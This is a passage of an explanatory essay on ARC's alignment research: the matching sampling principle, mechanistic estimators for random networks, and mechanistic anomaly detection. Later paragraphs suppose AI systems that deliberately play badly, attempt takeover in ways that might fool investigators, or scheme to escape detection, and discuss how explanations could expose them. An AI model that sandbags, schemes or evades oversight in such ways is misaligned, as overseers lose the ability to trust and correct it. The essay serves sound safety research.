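Since 2025, ARC has organized its work around a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. Running a model on 1/ε² random inputs gives an estimate whose expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the output. Here ε sets the precision and is unrelated to the tolerance in the earlier test. The conjecture is that for every type of model, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well in about the same time, if it is given a suitable explanation π that is at most a constant factor longer than the model's list of parameters.

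As it stands, π could cheat by just stating the average. ARC therefore splits the model's input into a context *c* and a remainder *x*, and requires the estimator 𝔾 to be accurate for randomly chosen contexts:

E_c[(𝔾(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(*M*_θ(*c*, *x*))]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. There are too many contexts for π to list an answer for each, so it has to describe something that helps with all of them. A second version of the principle adds that it should be possible to build π while training the model, using a similar amount of computation.

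The best evidence so far concerns untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use a refined form of cumulant propagation to estimate a given network's average output over random inputs. The networks are multilayer perceptrons with random weights, which simply alternate between multiplying by a grid of weights and applying a fixed nonlinear function.

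They prove that, for networks of a fixed depth, the method matches the accuracy of sampling and is faster by a factor equal to the network's width, as long as the width and the required accuracy are high enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions. In experiments with a more common activation function, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation.

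The method has a larger advantage for rare events. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it can sometimes estimate a probability of 1/(100*N*) to within 30% using about as much computation as *N* samples. A batch of *N* samples would contain such an event only about 1% of the time. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In practice, the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimized it for hardware. ARC has since set up a public contest to improve on its estimates, starting with networks of eight hidden layers.

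None of this carries over directly to trained networks. In a random network, tracking the simplest departures from a bell curve is enough, but training can make particular higher-order relations important. ARC expects to need some form of advice about which relations to track, updated slightly with every training step. One idea is to describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw, though ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. By late 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained.

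Researchers are still far from explaining networks completely. ARC offers *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a set of hard tests for anyone pursuing that goal. In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano said that explaining all of them would be "a huge milestone".

### From an average to one output

If ARC had an accurate mechanistic estimator for any trained network, the estimator would give 0.5000005 for the average of *A* in the diamond example. It could also give 0.0000005 for the frequency of double noise without a diamond, without drawing the roughly two million samples it takes to see one case. But someone would first have to know that double noise was the failure to ask about. ARC wanted to compare reasons partly to avoid having to know the failure in advance.

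Averaging over a single input doesn't distinguish a real diamond from tampering. If the distribution contains only the input *x\**, the average output is the output on *x\**. That output is 1 in both cases, so an estimator that returns 1 for both is perfectly accurate. The tolerance test distinguishes them by removing part of the explanation and checking whether the estimate changes. The matching sampling principle covers accuracy only when the estimator has all of π. It doesn't require π to have removable parts or set a standard for the estimate when a part is missing.

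Good estimates could still expose some individual failures. A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked how an explanation of a chess program would reveal that the program had decided to play badly. Christiano answered that the estimator would never report that the program wasn't trying, but that its estimate of the program's chance of winning a particular game would be lower when it wasn't, because the explanation has to include how trying leads to winning. This would also avoid Matolcsi's objection about chess, since it relies on the rules of the game and the workings of the network and doesn't have to match exhaustive search.

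Christiano would treat an attempted takeover similarly, by asking how likely people would be to find something horribly wrong if they investigated. The estimated probability should jump when the attempt begins, unless the takeover would also fool the investigators. One could then ask about a more thorough investigation, with every AI system shut down at the most revealing moment. He thinks answers to such questions would provide most of what people want, but calls them "far from bulletproof". At some point, he says, people will have to refer to the causes of what they observe and not only to the observations. Those are the cases that need a definition of "the same reason".

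### Where ARC leaves the definition

Winer's overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), lists five ingredients of ARC's plan. The first four are estimators, tools for finding structure during training, a way to handle real-world data, and something to align a model to. The fifth, mechanistic anomaly detection, is the only one marked optional. Winer writes that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture" or provided serious evidence for it. He can't say how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has mostly set this work aside while trying to explain why models perform well at all.

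Winer speaks for himself, not for ARC, but Christiano's account is compatible with his. When Christiano returned as executive director in August 2026, he described ARC's plan as finding explanations of how a model behaves in training, using them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and training it on those predictions. Only a footnote mentions his hope of training models according to the causes of what people observe.

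He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. In *Returning to ARC*, he puts the chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon at "less than 50-50", and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations automatically, do so for models trained on real data, and produce estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling can't. They don't explicitly include deciding whether two outputs have the same reason, so the 10% doesn't apply to defining "the same reason".

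ARC has become more definite about what an explanation must cover. In his 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano recalls that ARC used to expect some facts inside a model, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns, to remain unexplained. He worried that "the model tells the truth" might also go unexplained, which could let a scheming model escape detection. ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system and accept unexplained facts only about the outside data, preferring the simplest ones. "The model always behaves nicely" would be about as complicated as the model itself, so it shouldn't qualify as an acceptable unexplained fact.

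This makes an explanation less likely to leave out the mechanism that matters. It doesn't determine which mechanisms to group together, since a complete account of the two sensors includes the diamond, its direction and the double noise. A reader of *Returning to ARC* made a similar point about alignment in general. The reader argued that to use an explanation, people have to decide which differences inside a model they can ignore. The same computation can be simplified in endlessly many ways, and on this view a complete description of the mechanism doesn't determine which one to use.
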